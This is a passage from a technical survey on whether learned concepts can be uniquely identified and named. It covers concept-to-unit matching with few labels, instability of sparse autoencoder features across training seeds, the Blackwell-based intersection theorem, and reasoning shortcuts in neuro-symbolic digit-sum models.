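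The researchers ran ten trials on artificial data that met their conditions. The units correlated better with the true concepts on this data than on data generated without the structural conditions, where most concepts stayed mixed. The researchers then trained on five sets of real images and redrew pictures while changing one unit at a time. For pullovers, three of the units changed sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. For ankle boots, they changed heel height, ankle width and toe width. The researchers chose these names after looking at the pictures, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with someone else's labels. They report that some concepts stayed mixed on photographs of human faces.

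### Matching units to concepts with few labels

Fokkema and colleagues replace this naming by eye with a statistical procedure and calculate how many labelled examples it needs. The units come from an earlier stage, which can use any method with an identifiability theorem. The analysis assumes that this stage has worked perfectly and that the person's concepts correspond one to one to the same factors. Each human concept H_i is then a function of one unit C_j, plus label noise, and the procedure has to find the unit and the function.

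For each concept, the procedure fits a formula that predicts the concept's label from all the units at once. The formula may use several features of each unit, such as pieces of a curve. A penalty called the group lasso pushes all of a unit's weights towards zero together, so units that don't help predict the label tend to drop out. The unit with the largest remaining weights is the concept's match. If two concepts match the same unit, the procedure picks the one-to-one assignment with the largest total weight.

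With d concepts, p features per unit, label noise of standard deviation σ and a permitted error E in the weights, it is enough to have

n ≥ 64c²σ² × (p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)) / E²

labelled examples, each with a value for every concept. All the estimates are then within E of the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The number c depends on how strongly the units correlate. If no correlation exceeds 1/(14a), for some a greater than 1, then c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)).

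Suppose there are ten concepts, with one feature per unit and δ = 0.05, and that each unit has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, with label noise of 0.1. The error must stay below half the true weight to find the right unit, so E = 0.5. If a = 2, then c is about 4.4 and the formula gives 2,505 examples. With 1,000 concepts it gives only 4,475, because d appears only inside a logarithm, but each example then needs 1,000 labels. Using ten features per unit instead of one would raise the original figure to 3,664. Estimating the weights to within 0.1 in the original setup would take about 62,600 examples.

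Correlation raises the number of examples needed the most. Setting a = 2 allows correlations of up to 0.036. Allowing 0.065 raises the requirement from 2,505 examples to about 162,500, and above 1/14, or 0.071, the theorem no longer applies. The 0.036 limit is so tight that, in a sample of 2,505, at least one of the 45 pairs among ten completely independent units would usually exceed it by chance.

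In practice the procedure did much better than the formula. Fokkema and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten hidden variables and on rendered images of 3D objects. For the earlier stage they used iVAE (Khemakhem and colleagues' method) and two methods that learn from sequences, DMS-VAE and CITRIS. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong unit, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows how much of a concept's variation its correct unit explained.

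| Data and earlier stage | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Variation explained at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Artificial, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 28% |
| 3D objects, CITRIS | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

A hundred labelled examples were often enough, even where correlations may have exceeded the limit. With iVAE on the artificial data, 10,000 labels gave every unit the right name, but the units explained only 28 per cent of the variation in their concepts (last column). Replacing the linear formula with a neural network raised this to just 31 per cent. The problem arises in the earlier stage, so more labels in the matching stage can't fix it.

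The phrase "without interventions" in the paper's subtitle is accurate for the matching, but the earlier stage may still need interventions. CITRIS, for example, learns from sequences that include interventions on the factors.

### Why the names have to come from people

The theorems about filtered images and about classes identify the units only up to reordering and some relabelling of each unit. Better mathematics cannot remove this limit, because swapping two units and adjusting the rest of the model gives exactly the same images. Fokkema and colleagues overcome it only by using labels.

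A few labelled images can be enough to attach the names. For example, if ten units each follow a different concept perfectly, but each may rise or fall with its concept along an unknown curve, then units and concepts can be matched only by the order in which they rank the labelled images. An order and its reverse count as the same, because a unit may fall as its concept rises. Three images therefore have only three distinct orders, which is too few to tell ten units apart, while four images have twelve. So at least four images are needed, each with a value for all ten concepts, and they must be chosen so that no two concepts rank them in the same order or in reverse. The formula of Fokkema and colleagues gives a number in the thousands because it allows for noisy labels and for examples that were not carefully chosen.

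The other two methods also rely on human judgement, at an earlier stage than it may seem. The proof by Rajendran and colleagues doesn't use the names of the concepts behind each selection, but a person made the selections, and her idea of "dark red" decides what the unit learns. This brings the guarantee closer to H than one about factors alone. She has also judged a great many images, which is a form of concept labelling. In the method that uses classes, the theory can recover which unit goes with which classes. Someone who knows that only turtles and tortoises have shells could name the "shell" unit from that pattern, which in effect labels whole classes at once.

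Labels can also show that it is wrong to match a concept to a single unit. If "ripe" depends on both colour and softness, no single unit will predict it well. Fokkema and colleagues extend their theorem to concepts that depend on a group of units, but the extension requires knowing the groups beforehand.

### Whether real data are varied enough

Some of the conditions are easy to check. The correlation limit applies only to the units' outputs, so anyone with the model can check whether it holds. A person who has filtered a collection can look up which concepts she selected by and check whether, for every pair, she sometimes selected by one without the other. But she can't verify that her choices followed a bell curve, because the true values of H are hidden.

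For classes, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* shows that, with unlimited data, one can recover the table of classes and concepts even if the rule about pairs fails, and then use the table to check whether the rule holds. But this relies on the paper's other assumptions, including independence within each class, and those concern quantities nobody observes.

There is little evidence about real data beyond the researchers' own judgement. The same paper argues that the classes in a real data set will almost never all have the same distribution. That is surely right, but it supports only separating class-dependent concepts from background properties such as lighting. The rule about pairs requires much more. Rajendran and colleagues write that the training data of powerful language models are so diverse that they "essentially satisfy" the core assumptions, but do not test this.

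A large data set can still break the rule. Every living animal with feathers has a beak, so no class has feathers without a beak. Turtles have beaks but no feathers, which is enough to stop the "feathers" unit from responding to beaks. But the "beak" unit may still respond partly to feathers, however many animal photographs someone collects. An artist could supply the missing class by drawing feathered animals without beaks, if someone had already noticed which two concepts needed separating.

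## Concepts extracted from a trained network: sparse autoencoders and random mixing

The methods so far build a layer of concepts into the network's design before training. A large language model has no such layer. It learned to predict text, and nobody assigned meanings to the numbers inside it. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer computes a list of numbers, its activation A. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so people look for concepts in combinations of numbers instead.

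The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained afterwards on stored activations. Its encoder turns A into a much longer list of units C, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each unit, stored as a column of a matrix D, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active units:

C = σ(WA + b)  and  Â = DC + b′

Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to bring Â close to A. The function σ and, in older designs, a penalty on active units keep most of C at zero. The now common TopK design keeps only the k largest values. Training uses no human names for concepts. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a unit is active and names it.

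### Different starts, different concepts

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If an SAE found the concepts that the network really uses, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the units one to one across the two SAEs, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two units' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

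The two runs shared only 42 per cent of their units. For SAEs with 131,000 units trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's units appeared in none of the others. Some of these units were easy to interpret. One run had a unit for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. Overlap fell when the SAE had more units or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training.

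*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the same point, but it mainly compares SAEs with different numbers of units. Between SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of units had a close counterpart. Those SAEs were mostly smaller and used the older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found more stable.

Leask and colleagues show that the size of an SAE changes which concepts it finds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six units, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine units, one for each combination, with only one active. Training for sparsity favours the larger SAE's solution. The researchers found real cases of such combined units by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE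 split a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

### Progress in 2026

Newer work has found more agreement between runs in some settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and k = 64. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most units reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable units were active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones), responded more to surface patterns such as word fragments, and contributed little to reconstructing the activation. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region along different directions. The size and brightness axes had the same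 problem, since rotating them left the data unchanged.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the units from several runs and built an SAE from those that recurred most. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a different training method improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, looked stable only because the runs shared a starting point.

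The share of stable units still depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of units were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the share is often below 50 per cent.

Even these percentages may be too high. Several of these studies used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. When the size and brightness axes were rotated by 45 degrees, each new unit had a similarity of 0.707 with an old one, so two runs that differed only by that rotation would count as having found the same concepts.

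Two SAEs that learn the same directions can still describe the same input differently. Let "blue" be the direction (1, 0), "square" the direction (0, 1), and "blue square" the direction (0.71, 0.71) between them. The activation (2, 1) is 2 × blue + 1 × square, but it is also 1 × blue + 1.41 × blue square. Both codes are exact and use two units, so one SAE could produce the first and another the second. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries of directions always leave this ambiguity, however the encoder works. They also show that the codes become nearly unique if the directions that occur together are close enough to perpendicular and the data meet certain conditions. Their modified SAE, which also allows negative values, was more stable than the standard TopK design and reconstructed activations more accurately.

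### Concepts as hidden causes of activations

Squires and Ravikumar ask which assumptions would make extracted concepts unique in the first place. They treat the concepts as hidden causes of the activations, in what they call a latent concept generative model. It has two parts:

- Q, a probability distribution over concept values
- K, a mixing kernel, which sends each concept value c to a probability distribution over activations

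To produce an activation, draw c from Q and then draw A from K(· | c). Doing this many times gives the distribution of activations, written P = KQ. The extractor follows from the same two parts by Bayes' rule:

probability of c given activation a = K(a | c) × Q(c) / P(a)

The randomness here runs from concepts to activations, whereas the random map α ran from factors to concepts.

Their smallest example has only two activations, u and v, and two models that explain them.

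| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | a (3/4), b (1/4) | c (1/2), d (1/2) |
| What they produce | a gives u with probability 2/3 and v with 1/3; b always gives v | c always gives u; d always gives v |
| Reading of u | certainly a | certainly c |
| Reading of v | a or b, equally likely | certainly d |

In the first model, u comes only from a, so its probability is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Activation v comes from a with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and from b with probability 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The second model directly gives u and v a probability of 1/2 each, so no amount of activation data can distinguish the two models.

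The two extractors still give different readings. Given v, the first model's extractor assigns probability 1/2 to each of a and b, because each contributed 1/4, while the second model's extractor assigns probability 1 to a single concept. Renaming the concepts cannot remove this difference. It also matters for steering a network by setting its concepts, since setting the concept to a produces u two times in three, while setting it to c produces u every time.

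### Noise in the measurement or variety in the concepts

The two models are related. Let T be a kernel that sends a to c with probability 2/3 and to d with probability 1/3, and always sends b to d. Then

Q′ = TQ  and  K = K′T

where the primes mark the second model. The first equation holds because c gets 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The second holds because K′ only turns c into u and d into v, so T followed by K′ does exactly what K does. When both equations hold for some T, Squires and Ravikumar call the first model Blackwell coarser than the second, after the statistician David Blackwell. Two models related in this way always produce the same activations, since KQ = K′TQ = K′Q′.

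Coarsening moves randomness from the concepts into the measurement. A fair choice between u and v contains 1 bit of variation. In the second model, all of it comes from the concepts. In the first, only 0.31 bits come from the concepts, and the other 0.69 bits are noise in how a is measured.

Squires and Ravikumar add that the finer model's concepts have the higher entropy, which is true here (1 bit against 0.81) but not in general. Suppose a and b are equally common, a gives u 90 per cent of the time and b gives u 50 per cent of the time. The finer, noise-free model then has concepts with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, whose entropy is 0.88 bits, less than the 1 bit for a and b. In every case, though, the coarser model's concepts carry no more information about the activations than the finer model's do.

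Two models can also produce the same activations when neither is coarser than the other. In a third model, e and f are equally common, e gives u with probability 3/4, and f gives u with probability 1/4, so the activations are again half u and half v. No mixture of e and f can imitate b, because b never gives u and both e and f sometimes do. No mixture of a and b can imitate e, because neither gives u with probability above 2/3.

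### The intersection theorem

To rule out such cases, Squires and Ravikumar restrict the kernels. A set of kernels is Blackwell reducible if every kernel in it has the form

K = B ∘ g

Here g is a function that maps different concepts to different points, and it may differ from model to model. B is a noisy step that all the models share. B must be separating, meaning that different input distributions give different output distributions.

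The first two models break this condition. The function g can only move the concepts' probabilities to new points, so B would have to produce the same half-and-half output from weights of 3/4 and 1/4 in one model and 1/2 and 1/2 in the other.

For a reducible set, two models with the same activations must each be coarser than the other. If g is also continuous and every concept value can occur, they differ only by an invertible relabelling τ of the concepts, with Q′ = τQ and K = K′ ∘ τ. The question is then which relabellings the assumptions still allow. Let

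- T(Q) be the relabellings that turn some permitted concept distribution into another permitted one
- T(K) be the relabellings that can be absorbed by switching from one permitted kernel to another
- S be the list of changes that count as harmless

The intersection theorem states that if

T(Q) ∩ T(K) ⊆ S

then the concepts are identifiable up to S. (The permitted distributions must also agree on which sets of concept values are impossible.) Xi and Bloem-Reddy had proved this for models without random mixing.

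Additive noise shows how the theorem works with it. Suppose that

A = g(C) + ε

where the noise ε is independent of the concepts and follows one fixed bell curve. The shared step B adds this noise. To see that B is separating, use characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by the strength of its ripples at each frequency t. Adding independent noise multiplies them:

χ_A(t) = χ_ε(t) × χ_g(C)(t)

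If the noise ε follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its characteristic function is χ_ε(t) = exp(−σ²t²/2). This shrinks as |t| grows but never reaches zero, so one can divide by it to recover the distribution of g(C) exactly, which leaves the same problem without noise.

The noise has to be the same in every permitted model, because otherwise noise can again be exchanged for variety. If A is a single number with a bell-curve distribution of variance 2, a signal of variance 1 with noise of variance 1 fits it perfectly, and so does a signal of variance 1.5 with noise of variance 0.5.

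### Older results as special cases

Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, assumes that the concepts are independent and that g is linear. Linearity alone leaves all invertible linear relabellings in T(K). If each concept has variance 1, independence narrows these to rotations and reflections. If at most one concept follows a bell curve, the rotations that mix concepts are also ruled out, as with the square and the diamond.

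Squires and Ravikumar present this as Pierre Comon's 1994 result and state that only the order of the concepts is left undetermined. Their proof overlooks changes of sign. Replacing a concept with its negative leaves it independent of the others, with the same variance and no closer to a bell curve. Flipping the sign of the matching column of g then cancels the change.

They also recover the theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins (1968) on mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, where each concept is a cluster and the mixing really is random. Unlimited data determine the clusters, except for their names, but don't determine what a particular activation means. If two equally common clusters have standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 1, an activation of 0.5 is equally likely to come from either, even if the model is known exactly.

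The third result, from Aharon and others in 2006, matters most for SAEs. It concerns activations that are sums of at most s directions from a long list, with no noise. The directions and the concepts' values are then identifiable up to order and scale if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The directions for blue, square and blue square fail this test when s = 2, because any four directions would have to be independent and these three already lie in one plane.

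### What the theorem would add for sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE doesn't enforce the condition on its directions, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. If the directions pass, there is reason to expect a unique answer within the stated set of models. The check would also help explain disagreement between seeds, because if the conditions held and two runs still disagreed, the cause would have to be the amount of data, the training or the fit.

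An exact check is infeasible for a large SAE, so they point to tests that need less computation, based on the largest cosine similarity m between any two directions, ignoring signs. The standard bound guarantees independence for any set of fewer than 1 + 1/m directions, but it is weak at realistic sizes. With 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, m is at least about 0.035 however the directions are arranged. The bound can therefore certify at most 14 concepts active at once, but Gerasimov and colleagues used 64. Trained SAEs do worse because, as Nelson and colleagues note, they often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, and an exactly opposite pair violates the independence condition.

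The theorem also requires that every set of up to s concepts sometimes occur together, which is a strong assumption. There are about 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 concepts out of 16,384, and many of those sets make no sense in any text. Nelson and colleagues assume less, but, as with the selections of red and large objects, they still require that no two concepts always occur together. Varied data might help here too, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends the intersection argument to distributions that change with an observed attribute.

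All of this assumes unlimited data. With additive noise, dividing by χ_ε(t) is exact in theory but can be unworkable with finite data. The noise shrinks a ripple in the signal with a wavelength of 1.26 standard deviations of the noise (t = 5 when σ = 1) to at most 4 millionths of its original strength. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so it would take about 70 billion activations to bring the error down to the size of the shrunken ripple, while Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens.

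Training may also settle on a solution that isn't the best fit. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's training objective. If they are right, a uniqueness theorem wouldn't remove the disagreement. But unstable units share a region and divide it differently, which suggests that real ambiguity plays a part too. An SAE also never rebuilds activations perfectly, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when no permitted model fits exactly.

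### Unique concepts that nobody uses

Even without these obstacles, the learned units could fail to match the intended concepts, as the colours and shapes show. Suppose each activation represents either nothing or one coloured shape. The activation for a coloured shape is the sum of its colour direction and its shape direction, multiplied by a strength that can take any value. There are nine such sums, and no two are parallel, so the theorem of Aharon and others applies with s = 1 and guarantees that the nine units are unique up to order and scale. These units stand for "blue square", "red circle" and so on, and none stands for "blue".

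The same guarantee doesn't apply to the six everyday words, because with s = 2 it would require some objects to be both red and blue, or both square and round. So in this case it applies only to the description that people wouldn't choose. To read off "blue", someone would have to notice that three of the nine units share a colour and combine them, using knowledge of colours that isn't in the theorem.

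## A fixed logical rule: traffic stops and digit sums

A logical rule can also give a model knowledge of how people use their concepts. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, this rule is the inference layer β. It stays fixed during training, and the extractor usually learns only from whether β produces the right answers from the extractor's concepts.

The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights has a correct rule and makes no wrong decisions. Many researchers had expected a correct rule to be enough, because a network that misread the world would presumably give wrong answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes the common view that wrong concepts resulted from a problem in training. One can count how many ways a given rule allows a network to misread the world and still give right answers.

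### How a rule trains the extractor

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and others introduced in 2018, is a programming language that connects neural networks to probabilistic logic. For an input x, the extractor assigns a probability p(c | x) to every complete description c. The probability of an answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ_c β(y | c) × p(c | x)

Here β(y | c) is 0 if the rule excludes y for the description c, and 1 if y is the only answer it allows. If the rule allows several answers, β divides the probability equally among them.

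In the driving task, where "red light" had a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the 0.92 for "stop" is the sum of the probabilities of three descriptions: a red light alone (0.72), both (0.18) and a pedestrian alone (0.02). Training on an image labelled "stop" increases this sum, but how it is divided among the three descriptions doesn't affect how well the model fits the label. If a pedestrian alone had 0.72 and a red light alone 0.02, the probability of "stop" would still be 0.92.

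Semantic Loss, another method, has the network predict the answer directly, alongside the concepts. During training, a penalty keeps the concepts consistent with the correct answer. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum, here −ln 0.92 = 0.08. After training, the network no longer uses the rule, so its answer can contradict the concepts it predicts.

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They usually compute the degree of "a or b" as a + b − ab, which again gives 0.92 for our image. But degrees of truth can differ from probabilities. If "red light" has a degree of 0.9, then "red light or no red light" has a degree of only 0.91, while its probability is 1.

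All three methods agree with ordinary logic when the extractor is certain of its concepts. An extractor that confidently reports the wrong concepts but always gets the right answer therefore does equally well under each.

### Counting the maps that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count reasoning shortcuts, the extractors that fit the training answers as well as possible with the wrong concepts. They make two assumptions:

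- The factors G and the style of the image, such as the weather or the colour of someone's coat, together determine the image, and one can recover both from it.
- The rule gives exactly one answer for each setting of the factors.

A pedestrian hidden behind a van breaks the first assumption, because the image looks the same with or without that person. The second assumption fails if the rule is one-way and requires only that the car stop for red lights and pedestrians, because both actions would then be allowed on an empty road.

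The theorem then counts the concept maps α that send each setting of the factors to a single description and always lead to the right answer:

number of maps = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The count includes the right map, α(g) = g, so a count above 1 means there are shortcuts. Random mixtures of maps that fit also fit, so if two maps fit, there are infinitely many solutions.

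If the count is exactly 1, the theorem guarantees that the concepts are identifiable for predictors based on probabilistic logic. Marconato and colleagues prove that every optimal solution for these predictors is a mixture of the maps in the count, and in this case the only map is the right one.

For the stop rule, write (1,0) for a red light alone and (0,1) for a pedestrian alone, and suppose that all four situations occur in the data. A map could send each of them to any of four descriptions, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. The empty road (0,0) must stay (0,0), because every other description would make the car stop. The other three situations can each become any of the three descriptions that mean "stop". This leaves

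1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps

and 26 of them are wrong.

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the number of maps when the data include every possible situation. If n_y descriptions lead to the answer y, the number of maps is the product of n_y^(n_y) over all answers. This product equals 1 only if every answer has a single description.

The number of maps grows very quickly. If the rule gives the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), each answer has four descriptions, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, a standard test in this field, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸. Arithmetic has no exceptions or vague terms, so even a correct rule evidently does little to determine what the concepts mean.

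### From 27 maps to one

Suppose the car must also answer a second question: are there both a red light and a pedestrian? Only the description (1,1) gives "yes", so scenes with both must keep that description, and no other scene can have it. The faulty extractor from the driving example, which never reports pedestrians, now fails. A red light alone and a pedestrian alone can each still be described as either one, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 maps:

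| | Red light alone is read as | Pedestrian alone is read as |
|---|---|---|
| Right map | red light | pedestrian |
| Swap | pedestrian | red light |
| Always a red light | red light | red light |
| Always a pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |

If we also require different situations to have different descriptions, only the right map and the swap remain, because the last two maps each give two situations the same description. No further question that treats the two concepts alike can distinguish the right map from the swap.

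Labelling one situation is enough to rule out the swap. If someone marks the scenes with a red light and no pedestrian as "red light", only the correct map still fits. This assumes that the extractor treats every scene of that kind in the same way, and in practice, getting it to do so may take many labelled images.

The order of these steps affects how much labeling is needed. With the label but neither of the other additions, 3 × 3 = 9 maps would remain. The second question and the ban on merging rule out most of the maps without any concept labels. As with varied data, the model can learn the distinctions first and get the names afterwards from a few labels. Naming the concepts afterwards can fix a swap but not a merger, because merged concepts no longer contain the distinction.

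### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes, each of which corresponds to a part of the formula.

The rule determines which descriptions give the same answer. If the car had to report 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), each of the four situations would give a different number, and only the correct map would always give the right number.

The training data determine how many situations the map has to get right. If pedestrians always appeared with a red light, the extractor could describe a lone pedestrian in any of four ways, and the number of maps would rise from 27 to 36. One of the new maps would label a lone pedestrian as an empty road.

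The training objective determines which maps count as successes. All 27 do if it scores only the answers, but fewer do if it also requires different situations to look different.

The extractor's architecture determines which maps it can learn. The count of 256 maps above applies to a network that takes the whole image as input and can output any description for any scene. A network with a more restricted architecture may be unable to learn most of the wrong maps.

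A remedy can act on any of these. Applied one at a time to the stop rule, with all four situations in the data, the remedies whose effect has a proof give these counts:

| Addition | What it requires of α | Maps left |
|---|---|---|
| None | the right action | 27 |
| Labels for one situation (red light alone) | α(1,0) = (1,0) | 9 |
| Reconstruction | different situations get different descriptions | 6 |
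| Second task (both present?) | the right answer to both questions | 4 |
| Separate processing of lights and people | each unit depends only on its own factor | 1 |

### What the remedies cost

Training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task whose rule joins theirs with "and". Someone has to supply answers for each task, and the extra task must distinguish the right concepts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues use a small problem with two training examples, images of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The same network reads each digit. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps from images to digits fit both examples.

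If the network must also output whether the left digit is larger, 15 maps remain. If it must output the product instead of this comparison, 4 remain. Reading every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 changes neither the sum 9 nor the product 20, and swapping 2 and 3 likewise preserves their sum and product. The overview's statement that the sum and the product together leave only the right map does not account for these swaps.

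More examples of the original task work better here, and two well-chosen sums are enough to remove all 59 shortcuts. Given a pair of 5s with the sum 10, the network has to read 5 correctly, and therefore also 4. Given a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, it then has to read 3 correctly, and therefore also 2.

Another way to improve the rule, which the overview suggests, is to add that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian stands in front of a green light, an extractor that reports a red light would then break the rule, but only if it also correctly reports the green light. An unrestricted extractor could report a red light and no green light, which satisfies the new rule and still makes the car stop. The rule for sums can't be edited, because any change would make it something other than addition.

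Concept labels are the most powerful remedy when they cover every situation, because then only the right map fits. If they cover only some situations, the extractor can match those labels and still misread the other situations. Under the stop rule, labels used without any other remedy have to cover all three situations that mean "stop". Marconato and colleagues show that the number of situations that need labels grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of concepts.

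Reconstruction adds a decoder that redraws the image from its description, as in a GlanceNet. If a red light and a pedestrian had the same description, the decoder couldn't redraw both correctly. Reconstruction therefore prevents different scenes from sharing a description, but it still allows any exchange of descriptions that lead to the same answer. For the stop rule, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the three "stop" descriptions. For three-bit parity, reconstruction reduces the count from 65,536 to 576.

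The proof also assumes that the model keeps content and style separate. If the unnamed style units could also encode the pedestrian, the decoder could draw the pedestrian from them, and the concepts could stay merged. Images of busy streets are hard to redraw in any case, and a model may need outlines of the objects to do it.

Separate processing restricts the network instead. In the driving task, one network could process only the traffic lights and another only the people near the road. The first must then detect every red light, because otherwise the car would drive through a red light when nobody is in the road. By the same argument, the second must detect every pedestrian, so only the right map fits. For digit sums, the same network can process each image separately. Its outputs for two images of the same digit d must then add up to 2d, so it has to classify every d correctly, and the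 number of maps that fit falls from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to 1.

This result depends on the rule. Suppose the same network reads each bit in a parity task. The only error worth considering is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This changes the parity of three bits, so the answers are wrong, but it leaves the parity of two bits unchanged, so the shortcut still gives correct answers.

Objects are harder to separate in street scenes. A program has to find the people in the image before a network can process them separately. A program that does this reliably has already learned most of what "pedestrian" means, so the guarantee depends on that program.

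Some less demanding remedies have not been proved to reduce the count. One is to maximise the entropy of the concepts, which pushes the extractor to use all their values about equally often. This discourages a "pedestrian" unit that never fires, but it can also favour a wrong map. Suppose half of all scenes have a red light and, independently, one in ten has a pedestrian. An extractor could report red lights correctly but report a pedestrian whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car would always act correctly, and the "pedestrian" unit would fire in 55 per cent of scenes. This is much closer to half than the true 10 per cent, so the wrong extractor would score better on the entropy term.

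Contrastive learning trains the network to give the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Like reconstruction, it tends to prevent mergers, and it is easier to train. But the alterations must preserve the image's meaning. For example, turning an image upside down is harmless for a 0 but changes a 6 into a 9.

The overview also lists smoothing and abductive learning. Smoothing keeps the extractor from becoming too certain, which rules out each of the 26 wrong maps on its own, but not mixtures of them. Abductive learning takes the descriptions that would give the right answer, picks the one closest to the network's current guess, and trains the network on it. If the guess was a shortcut, it already gives the right answer, so the method picks the shortcut itself.

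### The digit experiments

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn these shortcuts when they could just as well learn the right concepts. They trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on three-bit parity and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. For each method, they kept training new models until 30 answered almost perfectly.

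On parity, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On digit sums, 97 per cent of models trained with DeepProbLog had learned one, as had 83 per cent with Semantic Loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. With separate processing, no model learned a shortcut on either task, as expected from the counts. In practice, then, training nearly always produces a wrong map when nearly all the maps that fit are wrong.

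A harder test used separate processing throughout but only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. Eight pairs had two even digits and eight had two odd ones. A network could, for example, read a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7, because both pairs add up to 12. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, which combines missed and mistaken detections and runs from 0 to 100:

| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
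|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With no remedy added, the answers scored 85, 99 and 98. Random guesses among ten equally common digits would have a concept score of about 10, so a score near zero means the networks had learned to tell the digits apart but consistently mislabeled them. Reconstruction didn't help, which makes sense if the networks had swapped the digits' labels without giving two digits the same one.

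No remedy worked by itself, but labels and entropy together worked well for two of the three methods. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't determine which optimum training will reach. The third method, Semantic Loss, still did poorly, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that its separate network for the answers gives it too much freedom. Some remedies also made the answers worse. For instance, adding entropy to Logic Tensor Networks lowered the answer score from 98 to 82.

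The clearest success came from adding a second task in another experiment, where the models saw only three pairs of digits. When trained on the sums alone, all three methods had concept scores of about 0. When trained on the products alone, they scored between 38 and 78, and two of the methods never read one of the digits correctly. When trained on both tasks together, they scored between 98 and 100.

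### Rules that name the digits

Some newer work changes how the rule acts on the network. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) represents the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for a statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or its negation. The network gives each statement a degree of truth. If a rule requires several statements to hold, the method adds up how far each falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum of 0. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore give 0.7. When the network breaks a rule, the error can be traced directly to the statements responsible.

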